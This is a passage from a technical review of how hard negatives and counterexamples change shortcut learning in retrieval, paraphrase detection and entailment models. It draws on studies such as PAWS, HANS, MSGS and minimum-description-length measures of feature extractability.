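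Wei, Wang and colleagues (2025) found an even flatter result in *HQ-CLIP*. They had an image-text model write wrong captions that differ subtly from the right ones. Average accuracy over 38 test sets was 40.1%, 40.2%, 40.1% and 39.9% with one, two, three and four of these captions per picture. They chose one because more would take extra memory and computation. When they varied the weight of the hard-negative loss, accuracy was 39.9% at 0.2, 40.7% at 0.5 and 40.0% at 1, which looks more like noise than a clear peak.

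When Wei and colleagues added the hard negative captions to the other captions in the batch, the model did worse than they had hoped. They suggest that the hard negatives outnumbered the positives and that the two tasks interfered with each other. They therefore moved the hard negatives into a separate loss, where a larger number could not outweigh the ordinary captions. This may be why they saw no collapse like SNAP's, although they also tried far fewer negatives.

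### Gains in one domain and losses in another

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Bridging the Training-Inference Gap for Dense Phrase Retrieval*, found that hard negatives can improve performance on the training domain and hurt it on others. In phrase retrieval, a system stores embeddings for phrases from Wikipedia and answers a question with the closest phrase. They trained such a system on Natural Questions, then ran the training questions through it. They took the ten highest-ranked phrases for each question and discarded those whose passage contained the right answer. They then continued training with one of the remaining phrases per question, using all the words in its passage as negatives.

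| Result | Natural Questions, without and with hard negatives | TriviaQA, without and with hard negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Right phrase ranked first | 43.5%, 44.0% | 51.3%, 47.0% |
| Right passage ranked first | 57.1%, 58.6% | 62.0%, 60.3% |
| Right passage in the top 20 | 83.7%, 83.4% | 80.6%, 79.6% |

The loss of 4.3 points on TriviaQA is much larger than the gain of 0.5 on Natural Questions. The loss remained even though Kim and colleagues had adjusted the question encoder on TriviaQA's training questions before the test.

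The hard negatives caused this despite their small weight in the loss, where a negative from the batch counted 256 times as much as a hard negative with the same score. Kim and colleagues suggest that the hard negatives led to overfitting because their passages were close to the original training data. The hard negatives may also have discouraged the model from using a clue that works well on TriviaQA, such as shared words, but we can't tell from the accuracies alone.

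Hard negatives don't always have this drawback, since they improved Zhang and Stratos's entity linkers on unseen worlds. Those linkers trained on eight worlds, whereas the phrase-retrieval system trained on one dataset, so variety may have prevented overfitting. Kim and colleagues also trained a version of their system on five datasets. Adding hard negatives to that version would have tested this idea, but they report no such results.

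### Negatives in entity recognition

In zero-shot entity recognition, even random negatives can supply missing counterexamples. The model receives a sentence and a list of types, such as "person, location", and must find names of those types in the sentence, including types absent from training. In *GLiNER*, Zaratiana, Tomeh and colleagues (2023) trained a model on a dataset that lists only the types present in each sentence. A model trained on such lists could learn that every listed type has a match. To prevent this, a developer can add random types that don't occur in the sentence.

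Zaratiana and colleagues took these absent types at random from other examples in the batch and report that they were useful. Their largest model averaged an F1 score of 60.9 out of 100 on seven datasets it had not trained on. *The Million-Label NER* (2026) describes a later model in the same family with a "maximum negative type ratio" of 1.0, which presumably allows at most one absent type for each type present. The absent types are mostly random negatives, though some will resemble a present type by chance.

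In *Rethinking Negative Instances for Generative Named Entity Recognition*, Ding, Li and colleagues (2024) varied a different kind of negative, the ordinary words around a name. Earlier systems learned to write out only the names and their types. Ding and colleagues trained their model to reproduce some of the surrounding words too, and tested it on types of text outside its training data.

| What the model writes | Zero-shot F1 |
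|---|---|
| Names only | 59.0 |
| Names and the nearest word on each side | 60.3 |
| The whole sentence | 61.0 |
| The whole sentence, with a tag on every word | 61.8 |

Most of the gain from context came from the nearest words. Ding and colleagues suggest that words such as "flew to" teach the model to recognise a place from its surroundings instead of memorising that New York is one. When they put ambiguous names such as Jordan, Amazon and Mercury after "flew to", the model consistently labelled them correctly. Hard negatives are expected to have a similar effect, but the longer output also gives the model more text to learn from.

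### Results by task

Large search systems can need many easy negatives. *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* (2020) reports that selecting hard negatives within each batch raised recall by 8.38% for people, 7% for groups and 5.33% for events. When the developers instead selected hard negatives from all possible results, recall rose as they increased the ratio of easy to hard negatives, and levelled off at 100 to 1. The table compares this result with the others.

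| Task and source | What varied | Range | Best setting | Effect on unseen data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition, Cai and colleagues | Which negatives remained, by difficulty | Slices of 5%, and all but the hardest 0.1% | All but the hardest 0.1% | Not tested |
| Matching pictures and captions, Giakoumoglou and colleagues | Synthetic captions per picture | 16 to 1,024 | 64 | Rose from 10.4% to 11.0%, then fell to 3.1% |
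| Matching pictures and captions, Wei and colleagues | Written wrong captions per picture | 1 to 4 | 1 or 2 | Almost none |
| New combinations of state and object, Li and colleagues | Weight of hard negatives | 1 to 10 | 3 | Rose from 53.8% to 54.1%, then fell to 53.6% |
| Phrase retrieval, Kim and colleagues | Hard negatives per question | 0 or 1 | 1 for the training domain, 0 for TriviaQA | Fell from 51.3% to 47.0% |
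| Entity recognition, Ding and colleagues | Ordinary words around each name | None to the whole sentence | The whole sentence | F1 rose from 59.0 to 61.0 |
| Social network search, *Embedding-based Retrieval in Facebook Search* | Easy negatives per hard negative | Up to 100 or more | 100 | Gains reported only for Facebook's own search |

### Why accuracy can rise and then fall

Random negatives teach a model the coarse layout of the embeddings, such as separating dog training from ferry timetables, while hard negatives teach it finer boundaries, such as the one between dog training and dogwood trees. A model that has seen only random negatives can gain a lot from a few hard ones. But if hard negatives then account for most of the push, the coarse layout can suffer, as it did in the two-feature model after training on the reversed pair alone.

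Cai and colleagues found that the hardest 5% of negatives were enough without any easy ones, which seems to contradict this. But they ranked the negatives again at every step, using the current model. If the model began to confuse dogs with ferries, pictures of ferries would move into the hardest 5% and training would correct the mistake. A fixed list of passages from a keyword search would not change in response to the model's new mistakes.

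*HQ-CLIP* makes the model learn coarse distinctions before it trains on hard negatives. Its hard-negative loss applies to a picture only if the model already ranks the right caption above the others in the batch. Wei and colleagues did not test this rule separately.

False negatives also contribute to the fall. They are most common among the hardest negatives, so developers often discard the highest-ranked candidates. *Nemotron ColEmbed V2* keeps only negatives whose similarity to the query is below 95% of the positive's. If the positive scores 0.80, a negative must score less than 0.76. Such a limit also removes some correctly labelled negatives, and Cai and colleagues found these useful even among the hardest 0.1%.

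### Why no single ratio works everywhere

A ratio counts negatives, but training depends on how hard they push. In a contrastive loss, if $N_h$ hard negatives all have the score $s_h$ and $N_r$ random ones all have the score $s_r$, then

$$\frac{\text{push from hard negatives}}{\text{push from random negatives}} = \frac{N_h}{N_r}\; e^{(s_h - s_r)/\tau}$$

The table shows how many random negatives it would take to push as hard as one hard negative whose cosine similarity to the query is 0.3 higher than theirs.

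| Temperature | Random negatives needed |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 4.5 |
| 0.07 | 73 |
| 0.02 | 3.3 million |

At a ratio of 100 to 1, random negatives would therefore dominate at the first temperature and have almost no effect at the last. The balance also shifts during training, because the gap between the scores changes.

The effect of weighting a hard negative also depends on the temperature $\tau$. Multiplying the negative's exponential by $w$ is the same as adding $\tau \log w$ to its score, so a weight of 10 adds 0.16 at a temperature of 0.07 but only 0.023 at 0.01.

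Studies also define "hard" differently. In *Beyond Recall Saturation* (2026), on legal search, the easy negatives are documents that an embedding model ranked 151st to 300th for the query. Many other developers would call those hard in a collection of millions. *Large Scale Retrieval for the LinkedIn Feed using Causal Language Models* (2025) defines a hard negative as a post that a member saw but did not respond to, whatever its wording. *Beyond Visual Similarity* (2026), on answering questions about pictures, divides similar candidates into four levels of difficulty, rather than using a single cut-off, and draws two from each.

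The size of the pool matters too. Giakoumoglou and colleagues always made their synthetic captions from the 256 hardest in the batch. SNAP gained 0.6 points with a batch of 4,096, where those are about 6% of the captions, but 0.3 points with a batch of 1,024, where they are 25% and so many of them are not especially hard. *RecFlow* (2024), a study of video recommendation, separated the share of hard negatives from the total number by keeping 200 negatives for each positive and replacing some of the random ones with hard ones.

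Developers therefore have to find the right setting by experiment, and the result can depend on the data they use. Kim and colleagues chose to keep their hard negatives after comparing models on Natural Questions, the dataset they had trained on. A comparison on TriviaQA would have favoured the version without them. For a model meant for unseen tasks, a developer would need to choose the setting using data from outside the training domain, then test the model on another task not used to make that choice.

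## Paraphrase and entailment: labelled data without counterexamples

A model can learn keyword matching without a contrastive loss. In ordinary classification, it assigns each example a label from a fixed list, such as "same meaning" or "different meaning" for a pair of sentences. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is again the negative logarithm of the correct answer's probability. The wrong answers are just the other labels, so a developer can't make them harder, and the choice of examples matters instead. If nearly all the pairs that share their words have the same meaning, a model that counts shared words gets most of them right, and training has little left to correct, as with random negatives. The equivalent of a hard negative is a pair of sentences that share their words but differ in meaning.

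### Questions with the same words

Zhang, Baldridge and He found in *PAWS* (2019) that Quora Question Pairs, a set of 400,000 pairs of questions from the website Quora, has almost no pairs that share their words but differ in meaning. The task is to decide whether two questions are paraphrases, that is, whether they ask the same thing. Most non-paraphrases in the data are related questions, which often share a topic but rarely share most of their words. Only about 1,000 pairs contain exactly the same words, and only 20% of those are non-paraphrases, which leaves about 200 counterexamples, or 0.05% of the data.

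Zhang and colleagues built a new dataset, also called PAWS, from pairs with the same or nearly the same words, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". They made many of them by swapping words:

1. A program labels the words and phrases of a real sentence by type, such as adjective or place name.
2. It rearranges them, putting only words of the right type in each position. A language model scores the results, and the program keeps the best one if it sounds nearly as natural as the original. "Can a bad person become good?" becomes "Can a good person become bad?"
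3. Human annotators correct or reject the new sentence without seeing the original.
4. Five annotators judge whether the two sentences mean the same, and the pair stays in the experiments only if at least four agree.
5. The researchers randomly switch the order of the two sentences, so that their position doesn't reveal which one came from the program.

The Quora version of PAWS has 12,665 pairs, 31% of them paraphrases. Swapping words in Wikipedia sentences changed the meaning in 88% of cases. A model trained on those pairs alone could have learned the opposite shortcut, that sentences with the same words differ in meaning. To balance the labels, the researchers also translated sentences into German and back, which usually changed the wording a little but kept the meaning. The Wikipedia version has 65,401 pairs, 44% of them paraphrases.

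They then trained six models on the Quora pairs, with and without 11,988 PAWS pairs. The table shows five of the models. The BiLSTM reads the words of each sentence in order, decomposable attention compares the words of the two sentences ignoring word order, and DIIN compares words and short phrases. AUC, the area under the precision-recall curve, measures how well a model ranks paraphrases above non-paraphrases, regardless of the threshold for labelling a pair a paraphrase.

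| Model | Accuracy on Quora | Accuracy on PAWS, without and with PAWS training | AUC on PAWS, without and with PAWS training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 83.2% | 29.0%, 30.0% | 27.1%, 27.3% |
| BiLSTM | 86.3% | 34.8%, 57.6% | 37.9%, 52.3% |
| Decomposable attention | 87.8% | 33.3%, 67.4% | 26.3%, 51.1% |
| DIIN | 89.2% | 32.8%, 83.8% | 32.4%, 77.8% |
| BERT | 90.5% | 33.5%, 85.0% | 35.1%, 83.1% |

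Without PAWS training, all the models did about as badly on PAWS as if they had labelled every pair a paraphrase, which would give roughly 30% accuracy. Adding the PAWS pairs to BERT's training data improved its accuracy on PAWS and left its accuracy on Quora unchanged at 90.5%.

A stricter threshold can't explain BERT's gain, though it might explain part of the gain in Miao and colleagues' question-matching experiment. BERT could tell the two kinds of pair apart after training on PAWS, but before that it could hardly do so at any threshold, since its AUC was 35.1% and a random ranking would have an AUC of about 30%.

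The bag-of-words model learned almost nothing from the counterexamples, and adding more wouldn't help, because it represents two sentences with the same words in nearly the same way. The BiLSTM and decomposable attention models improved by 23 and 34 points, but both still scored below the roughly 70% they would have gotten by always answering "not a paraphrase".

The AUC of both BERT and DIIN rose from about 30% to 74% with the first 6,000 PAWS pairs and was still rising when the pairs ran out. Training on one source also helped with the other, as these AUC scores for DIIN show.

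| Training data | PAWS from Quora | PAWS from Wikipedia |
|---|---|---|
| Quora pairs only | 32.4% | 46.0% |
| With PAWS from Quora | 77.8% | 70.5% |
| With PAWS from Wikipedia | 58.5% | 92.9% |
| With both | 87.0% | 93.4% |

The lesson carried over, with some loss, to new subjects and a new style of writing. Both versions rely on the same kind of word swap, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of counterexample.

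Keeping the ordinary Quora pairs in training, as Zhang and colleagues did, also matters. Michail, Clematide and Opitz (2024), in *PARAPHRASUS*, trained XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual relative of BERT, on the Wikipedia version of PAWS alone. It made errors on 15% of pairs in PAWS-X, a multilingual version of the test. But in another dataset, it accepted as paraphrases 47% of the pairs that people had rated 3 or lower out of 5 for similarity. The two sentences in every PAWS pair share most of their words, so the model was never trained on non-paraphrases with few words in common.

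### Three shortcuts in entailment

A premise entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis must be true whenever the premise is. "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge". "The actor was paid by the judge" does not entail it, although it has the same words as the first premise.

The standard training set for this task is MNLI, with 392,702 pairs labelled as entailment, contradiction or neutral. Crowd workers received the premises and wrote the hypotheses. Min, McCoy and colleagues (2020), in *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics*, suggest that the workers may have saved effort by reusing the premise's words in entailed hypotheses.

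*Right for the Wrong Reasons* (McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen, 2019) describes three shortcuts that MNLI could teach and counts the training pairs that support or contradict each one. Each shortcut is a special case of the one before it, so the counts overlap.

| Shortcut | The premise entails any hypothesis that … | Example of an error | Pairs that support it | Pairs that contradict it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
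| Lexical overlap | uses only the premise's words | "The doctor was paid by the actor", so the doctor paid the actor | 2,158 | 261 |
| Subsequence | is an unbroken stretch of the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced", so the actor danced | 1,274 | 72 |
| Constituent | is a complete grammatical unit of the premise | "If the artist slept, the actor ran", so the artist slept | 1,004 | 58 |

Even the 261 contradicting pairs may do little to discourage the shortcut. In 133 of them, the premise has a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care". A model can handle these by learning a rule about negation while keeping the overlap rule for everything else. The other 128 pairs make up only 0.03% of the data.

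Pairs with complete overlap of either kind make up only 0.6% of MNLI, so models probably also learn the shortcut from partial overlap. In *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples*, Yaghoobzadeh, Mehri and colleagues (2019) divided the number of words the two sentences share by the number of distinct words in the two combined. The average was 0.33 for entailed pairs and 0.22 for the others.

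McCoy and colleagues wrote HANS, a test of 30,000 pairs from 30 sentence templates, to detect the shortcuts. Every hypothesis uses only words from its premise, and half of the pairs are entailed. A model that relies on overlap gets all the entailed pairs right and all the others wrong.

BERT scored 84% on MNLI's test set. On HANS, it scored 95% to 99% on the three groups of entailed pairs, but on the non-entailed pairs it scored only 16% for lexical overlap, 4% for subsequence and 16% for constituent. It scored 0% on pairs that swap the subject and object, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". Three older models, including one that ignores word order, scored at most 11% on any group of non-entailed pairs.

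HANS was also hard for crowd workers, who averaged 76%, but unlike the models, they had nearly equal accuracy on entailed and non-entailed pairs. Three linguists averaged 97%.

A single BERT score on this test is also unreliable. McCoy and colleagues trained 100 versions of BERT on the same data, and these scored from 5% to 55% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs. That range includes both the 16% from 2019 and the 28% average that Min and colleagues use as their baseline.

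### Adding and removing counterexamples

Earlier work had shown that BERT can make verbs agree with their subjects, which requires telling subjects from objects. McCoy and colleagues therefore thought the failures on HANS came mainly from the MNLI data, and added 30,000 new examples from the 30 HANS templates to the training set. BERT then scored 100% on every group in HANS, and its MNLI score rose from 84.1% to 84.4%. The model that ignores word order reached only 26% on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs, and its MNLI score fell from 72.4% to 66.0%.

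BERT could have got its perfect score by memorising the templates. To check, the researchers trained it five more times, each time leaving a different six templates out of the added examples and testing it on those six. The table shows some of the results.

| Premise | Hypothesis | Entailed? | Accuracy with MNLI only | Accuracy with other templates added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The senators mentioned the artist. | The artist mentioned the senators. | No | 0% | 100% |
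| Probably the artists saw the authors. | The artists saw the authors. | No | 8% | 84% |
| The senators were helped by the managers. | The senators helped the managers. | No | 0% | 0% |
| The authors were supported by the tourists. | The tourists supported the authors. | Yes | 100% | 0% |
| Because the banker ran, the doctors saw the professors. | The banker ran. | Yes | 100% | 3% |

The first two rows are clear evidence that counterexamples of one kind can help with another. The passive sentences show that adding counterexamples can also introduce a new shortcut. When the researchers withheld the entailed passives but kept the non-entailed ones in training, BERT rejected every entailed passive in the test. When they withheld the non-entailed passives and kept the entailed ones, it accepted every non-entailed passive. In both cases, it seems to have learned a single label for all passive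 premises. Each counterexample therefore needs to be paired with another example that has the same construction and the opposite label.

The repaired BERT also did better on an outside test of comparisons, with sentences about one animal being nastier than another. On non-entailed pairs, accuracy rose from 28% to 73% for short sentences but only from 26% to 33% for long ones. The gain may have been smaller for long sentences because most HANS sentences are short.

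Zhang and Pavlick (2025), in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?*, ran the opposite experiment and removed the counterexamples. They trained Llama-2-7B, a much larger language model than BERT, further on machine-written pairs. In one version of this data, every entailed pair had complete overlap and no other pair did. Accuracy on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs in HANS fell towards zero as training went on.

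This selection also removed every entailed pair with new words in the hypothesis, so the missing counterexamples were not the only change. In the full set of 1.8 million machine-written pairs, 24,360 supported the overlap shortcut and 2,194 contradicted it. Training on random samples of that set did not consistently make the model worse on HANS.

### A few hundred swapped sentences

Far fewer than 30,000 examples can be enough. Min and colleagues took sentences from MNLI, swapped the subject with the object, and labelled each original and its swapped version "not entailed". For example, they paired "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" with "16 El Grecos contain this small collection". Some of these labels were wrong, because if a buyer met a seller, the seller probably met the buyer. The table shows BERT's average accuracy on HANS for each number of added pairs, over 100 training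 runs with no added pairs and 15 runs for every other number.

| HANS pairs | None | 101 | 405 | 1,215 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not entailed, subject and object swapped | 19% | 53% | 100% | 100% |
| Not entailed, with a relative clause | 33% | 53% | 77% | 83% |
| Not entailed, passive | 1% | 4% | 29% | 13% |
| Not entailed, all lexical overlap | 28% | 46% | 71% | 73% |
| Not entailed, subsequence | 5% | 9% | 25% | 23% |
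| Not entailed, constituent | 13% | 17% | 23% | 18% |
| Entailed, all lexical overlap | 96% | 93% | 77% | 77% |

The 405 pairs amount to about 0.1% of MNLI, and accuracy on MNLI stayed at 84%. The improvement extended to sentences with relative clauses, which none of the added pairs were meant to teach. Min and colleagues conclude that BERT could already represent who did what to whom, but that training on MNLI had not done enough to make it use this information. The number of counterexamples a model needs also depends partly on how easily it can already extract the right feature. Performance on passive sentences hardly improved, so BERT may have represented them less well.

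Accuracy on entailed pairs fell by 19 points, so the overall HANS score rose only from 57% to 62%. All the swapped pairs have the label "not entailed", so BERT probably became more likely to reject any pair with high overlap. A mixture of 405 swapped and passive pairs, some of them entailed, worked better overall, with 64% accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs and 92% on entailed ones.

Min and colleagues also paired swapped sentences with the original MNLI premises. These premises usually word things differently from the hypothesis, so the pairs often aren't counterexamples to keyword matching, as pairs with the same words are. With 1,215 original-premise pairs, accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs reached only 44%, compared with 73% with same-word pairs. The source sentences differed too, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Randomly shuffling the words of both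 sentences and assigning a random label brought no significant improvement.

### Counterexamples already in the data

Writing counterexamples requires knowing the shortcut. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues instead looked for counterexamples in the existing training data, using what they call forgettable examples. An example is forgettable if a model classifies it correctly at some point in training and wrongly later, or never classifies it correctly.

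They trained a simple bag-of-words model on MNLI for five passes through the data and recorded the examples it forgot, which numbered 63,390, or about 16% of the total. This model can use little besides the words themselves, so the examples it fails on include many where word overlap points to the wrong label. Among the forgotten examples, overlap averaged 0.26 for entailed pairs and 0.30 for the others, whereas in the full data entailed pairs overlap more. They then trained BERT for three passes on all of MNLI and three more on the forgotten examples alone, and did the same with the Quora pairs.

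| Model | MNLI | HANS | Quora pairs | PAWS from Quora |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 84.4% | 62.9% | 90.9% | 34.5% |
| BERT, retrained on forgettable examples | 83.1% | 70.5% | 89.0% | 48.8% |

Retraining on the same number of random MNLI examples raised the HANS score only to 63.6%, so the improvement depended on the choice of examples. XLNet, a larger pretrained model, improved from 76.1% to 83.1% on HANS and from 48.4% to 65.2% on PAWS.

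On PAWS, this is much less than the 85.0% that BERT reached with purpose-made pairs. The Quora data contains only about 200 same-word counterexamples, so the model has few to learn from during retraining. The forgettable examples probably also include many with wrong labels, since a model has trouble learning those too. The order of training also matters. BERT trained only on the forgettable examples scored 68.2% on MNLI, compared with 79.9% when trained on a random set of the same size.

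Part of the HANS gain comes from a change of threshold. Yaghoobzadeh and colleagues found that ordinary BERT could separate entailed from non-entailed HANS pairs to some extent, but only with a very high probability threshold for "entailment". After retraining, the usual threshold of 0.5 worked best. The method also did not improve results on several tests of other weaknesses. For one of them, the researchers had to collect the forgettable examples of a different simple model, which saw only the hypothesis. The simple model therefore has to rely on the same shortcut the developer wants to remove.

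*UNMASK* (2026) tests a method that automatically searches for shortcuts and then trains BERT to rely on them less. The method raised BERT's score on the non-entailed lexical overlap pairs from 9.5% with ordinary training to 54.3%, but the result varied by about 19 points between runs.

### Lexical overlap in newer language models

The BERT figures describe an older generation of models. *When Does Meaning Backfire?* (Min, Yang and Wein, 2025) repeated the BERT experiment and got 52% on HANS, with BERT answering "entailment" for 95% of the pairs. GPT-4o scored 82% on HANS and 91% on MNLI without training on either. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4o and probably do better.

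*Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?* (Yuan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) reports results separately for each shortcut. The models were given no examples and answered without written reasoning. The table adds BERT's 2019 scores for comparison.

| Model | Not entailed, lexical overlap | Not entailed, subsequence | Not entailed, constituent | Entailed, lowest and highest of the three groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
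| BERT, trained on MNLI | 16% | 4% | 16% | 95%, 99% |
| Llama 2 13B | 42.2% | 6.0% | 0.8% | 95.9%, 99.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 96.2% | 73.9% | 75.9% | 48.8%, 57.9% |
| Gemini Pro | 97.7% | 48.6% | 47.2% | 77.9%, 88.6% |
| GPT-4 | 100.0% | 73.5% | 80.0% | 95.8%, 96.7% |

Swapped words no longer misled GPT-4, but it still accepted about a quarter of the non-entailed subsequences. Llama 2 13B behaved much like BERT. Mistral scored high on non-entailed pairs, but it also rejected about half of the entailed ones, which makes those scores less impressive.

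Examples in the prompt can bring the shortcut back. When Yuan and colleagues gave the models three random MNLI examples, Llama 2 70B's accuracy on non-entailed lexical overlap pairs fell from 40.7% to 3.6%, and GPT-3.5's fell from 83.8% to 38.7%. GPT-4 stayed at 99.3%. Three such examples are very unlikely to include a counterexample to word overlap, but they may also have made the weaker models answer "entailment" more often for another reason, such as the labels in the examples.

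Fine-tuning on ordinary data still leaves large models weak on these tests. In *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025), Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues fine-tuned models with up to 32 billion parameters on 128 examples from MNLI or SNLI, an older entailment dataset. The best one, OLMo2 32B trained on SNLI, scored 98.0% on SNLI, 66.7% on HANS and 69.6% on PAWS. OPT 30B scored 96.1% on SNLI but only 58.8% on HANS and 49.7% on PAWS, where guessing gives 50%. Both tests have been public since 2019, so the models may have seen them in pretraining. The researchers checked, but in most cases couldn't tell.

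On PAWS-X, Michail and colleagues found that the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 made errors on 33% to 45% of pairs, depending on the prompt. The error rate was 45% when they asked whether two sentences were "paraphrases" and 38% when they asked whether the sentences were "expressing the same content", so some of the errors may reflect a looser definition of a paraphrase. On ordinary pairs with different meanings, Llama 3 made far fewer errors than the model trained only on PAWS.

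Newer models may also have trouble with hard positives, where the right answer uses different words. *Metaphor and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that language models tended to do worse on entailment with metaphors when the premise and hypothesis shared less wording. Accuracy was also lower on longer sentences, so it is unclear how much of the effect comes from the amount of shared wording.

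New datasets can still reward the shortcut unless their makers remove it. For *SEA-NLI* (2026), an entailment dataset about Southeast Asian cultures, the researchers guessed labels from word overlap alone, choosing "entailment" for the highest overlap, "contradiction" for the middle and "neutral" for the lowest. This gave an F1 score of 57% on the unfiltered data, compared with about 33% for random guessing among three equally common labels. Filtering reduced the score to 54% on the normal set and 40% on the hard set.

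## How many counterexamples a model needs

Some shortcuts disappear after very few counterexamples, but others persist. Min and colleagues' few hundred swapped sentences, for example, hardly helped BERT with passives. Much of the difference depends on which rule a model tends to learn when several fit the data, and on how easily it can detect the feature behind the right one.

### Data that fit two rules

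Training data are ambiguous if two rules both give the right answer for every example. The loss can then be equally low under either rule, so which one the model learns depends on its inductive bias, its prior tendency to learn some rules over others. Part of this bias comes from pretraining, in which a language model learns to predict words in a large amount of text before it is fine-tuned for a task.

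*Learning Which Features Matter* (Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced MSGS, a set of 20 ambiguous tasks that measure this preference. In each task, a model sorts sentences into two classes, and both a linguistic rule and a surface rule fit the training data. Any rule in the first column below can be paired with any in the second.

| Linguistic rule: the sentence … | Surface rule: the sentence … |
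|---|---|
| has a main verb ending in "-ing" | contains "the" |
| contains an adjective | has "the" before "a" |
| has an irregular past-tense verb | starts with "the" |
| has the structure of "Sue is eager to sleep", unlike "Sue is likely to sleep" | is longer than a set number of words |
| | Has Capitals Like a Title |

In one task, every positive training sentence has a main verb in "-ing" and contains "the", while every negative one has neither. A model can fit this data by learning the grammatical rule or by checking for "the", which is keyword matching in its simplest form. The two rules give different answers on the test sentences. For example, "These reports that all students built that school were impressing some children" is positive by the grammatical rule because its main verb is "impressing", but negative by the keyword rule because it doesn't contain "the".

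The linguistic bias score is the Matthews correlation between the model's answers and the linguistic labels on such sentences:

$$\text{LBS} = \frac{TP\cdot TN - FP\cdot FN}{\sqrt{(TP+FP)(TP+FN)(TN+FP)(TN+FN)}}$$

$TP$ and $TN$ count the positive and negative sentences that the model labels correctly by the linguistic rule. $FP$ counts the negative sentences it labels positive, and $FN$ counts the positive sentences it labels negative. The score is 1 for a model that always follows the linguistic rule, −1 for one that always follows the surface rule, and 0 for one that follows neither rule more often than the other. If the classes are the same size and the model is equally accurate on both, the score is twice its accuracy minus 1, so 75% accuracy gives 0.5.

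Warstadt and colleagues pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a close relative of BERT, on between 1 million and 1 billion words. They also tested the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words. They fine-tuned each model on each task, replacing 0%, 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the 10,000 training sentences with counterexamples to the surface rule.

| Words of pretraining text | Counterexamples at which the linguistic rule began to win |
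|---|---|
| 1 million | More than 100, if at all |
| 10 million | 30 to 100 |
| 100 million | 30 to 100 |
| 1 billion | 10 to 30 |
| About 30 billion | None in many cases |

Without counterexamples, only RoBERTa-base consistently showed some preference for the linguistic rules, and even it often chose the surface rule.

The other models could usually detect the linguistic features. Most did almost perfectly when Warstadt and colleagues fine-tuned them on unambiguous versions of the tasks. The main exceptions were models pretrained on fewer than 100 million words, which did poorly on adjectives and on the "eager to sleep" structure. The researchers left out runs where a model had failed the matching unambiguous task. Models therefore learn to represent a linguistic feature from much less text than they need to start preferring it.

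The number of counterexamples needed also depended on the surface rule. Models rarely relied on sentence length but strongly favoured capitalisation. When the word "the" predicted every label, RoBERTa-base usually followed the grammar even without counterexamples. When capitalisation competed with irregular verbs, RoBERTa-base needed 10 counterexamples, while the models pretrained on 100 million or 1 billion words needed 100.

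The amount of text may not be the only reason for the trend. RoBERTa-base's pretraining data also included news and web pages, while the other models' data came only from Wikipedia and books. The researchers also used smaller models for the smaller datasets.

A model's design can also make a large difference. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which teams trained models on a fixed set of 10 million or 100 million words. Two of the entries, ELC-BERT and Boot-BERT, were based on the same earlier model. ELC-BERT lets each layer combine the outputs of all the layers before it, while Boot-BERT learns partly by matching a running average of its own past versions. In the official results reported in *Mean BERTs make erratic language teachers* (2023), ELC-BERT scored 47.2 out of 100 on MSGS with 100 million words and 29.4 with 10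 million. Boot-BERT scored 27.7 and −9.7, so ELC-BERT did slightly better with 10 million words than Boot-BERT did with 100 million.

### Measuring how easy a feature is to extract

MSGS measures which of two features a model prefers after fine-tuning. Lovering, Jha and colleagues tried to predict that preference beforehand from how extractable each feature is, in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (2021). They call the feature that determines the right answer the target feature, and the one behind the shortcut the spurious feature.

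Their measure of extractability is the minimum description length, or MDL. It is the number of bits needed to send someone the labels that say which sentences have a feature, if the receiver already has the sentences:

1. Divide the sentences into blocks and send the labels for the first block at one bit each.
2. Train the model to detect the feature, using the labels sent so far.
3. Use its predictions to compress the labels for the next block. A label costs $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the model gave it.
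4. Repeat for the remaining blocks and add up the bits.

Encoding a label takes 1 bit if the model is guessing, but only 0.014 bits if the model gave that label a 99% probability. A low total means that the model quickly learned to detect the feature. The relative extractability of the target is $\text{MDL}(s)/\text{MDL}(t)$, where $s$ is the spurious feature and $t$ is the target. This ratio is above 1 when the target is easier to extract.

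Lovering and colleagues first trained a small network on 200,000 sequences of ten numbers. The spurious feature was always whether the sequence contained a 2, which took about 400 bits to describe, while the target feature varied.

| Target feature | Bits to describe it |
|---|---|
| The sequence contains a 1 | 290 |
| The first two numbers are the same | 175,740 |
| Two neighbouring numbers are the same | 242,200 |
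| The first and last numbers are the same | 397,640 |

The network stopped making errors on the easiest target once 0.1% of the training sequences were counterexamples, but it still failed on the hardest target when a large share of them were. For the hardest target, encoding the labels using the network's predictions took nearly twice as many bits as sending them without predictions, because the network overfitted and made confident mistakes.

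They then fine-tuned five language models to recognise grammatical sentences. In one of the 20 datasets, the target was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the spurious feature was a singular noun just before the verb. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" is a counterexample, since "lawyer" is singular but the sentence is ungrammatical. The researchers varied the share of counterexamples in the training data from 0% to 50% and noted the lowest share at which the model's F1 score exceeded 0.99. The table shows how this share correlated with extractability across the datasets. In both columns, a correlation closer to −1 means a better prediction.

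| Model | Relative extractability of the target | MDL of the spurious feature alone |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 | −0.71 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 | −0.73 |
| T5 | −0.67 | −0.27 |
| Older network with fixed word vectors | −0.58 | −0.49 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 | −0.45 |

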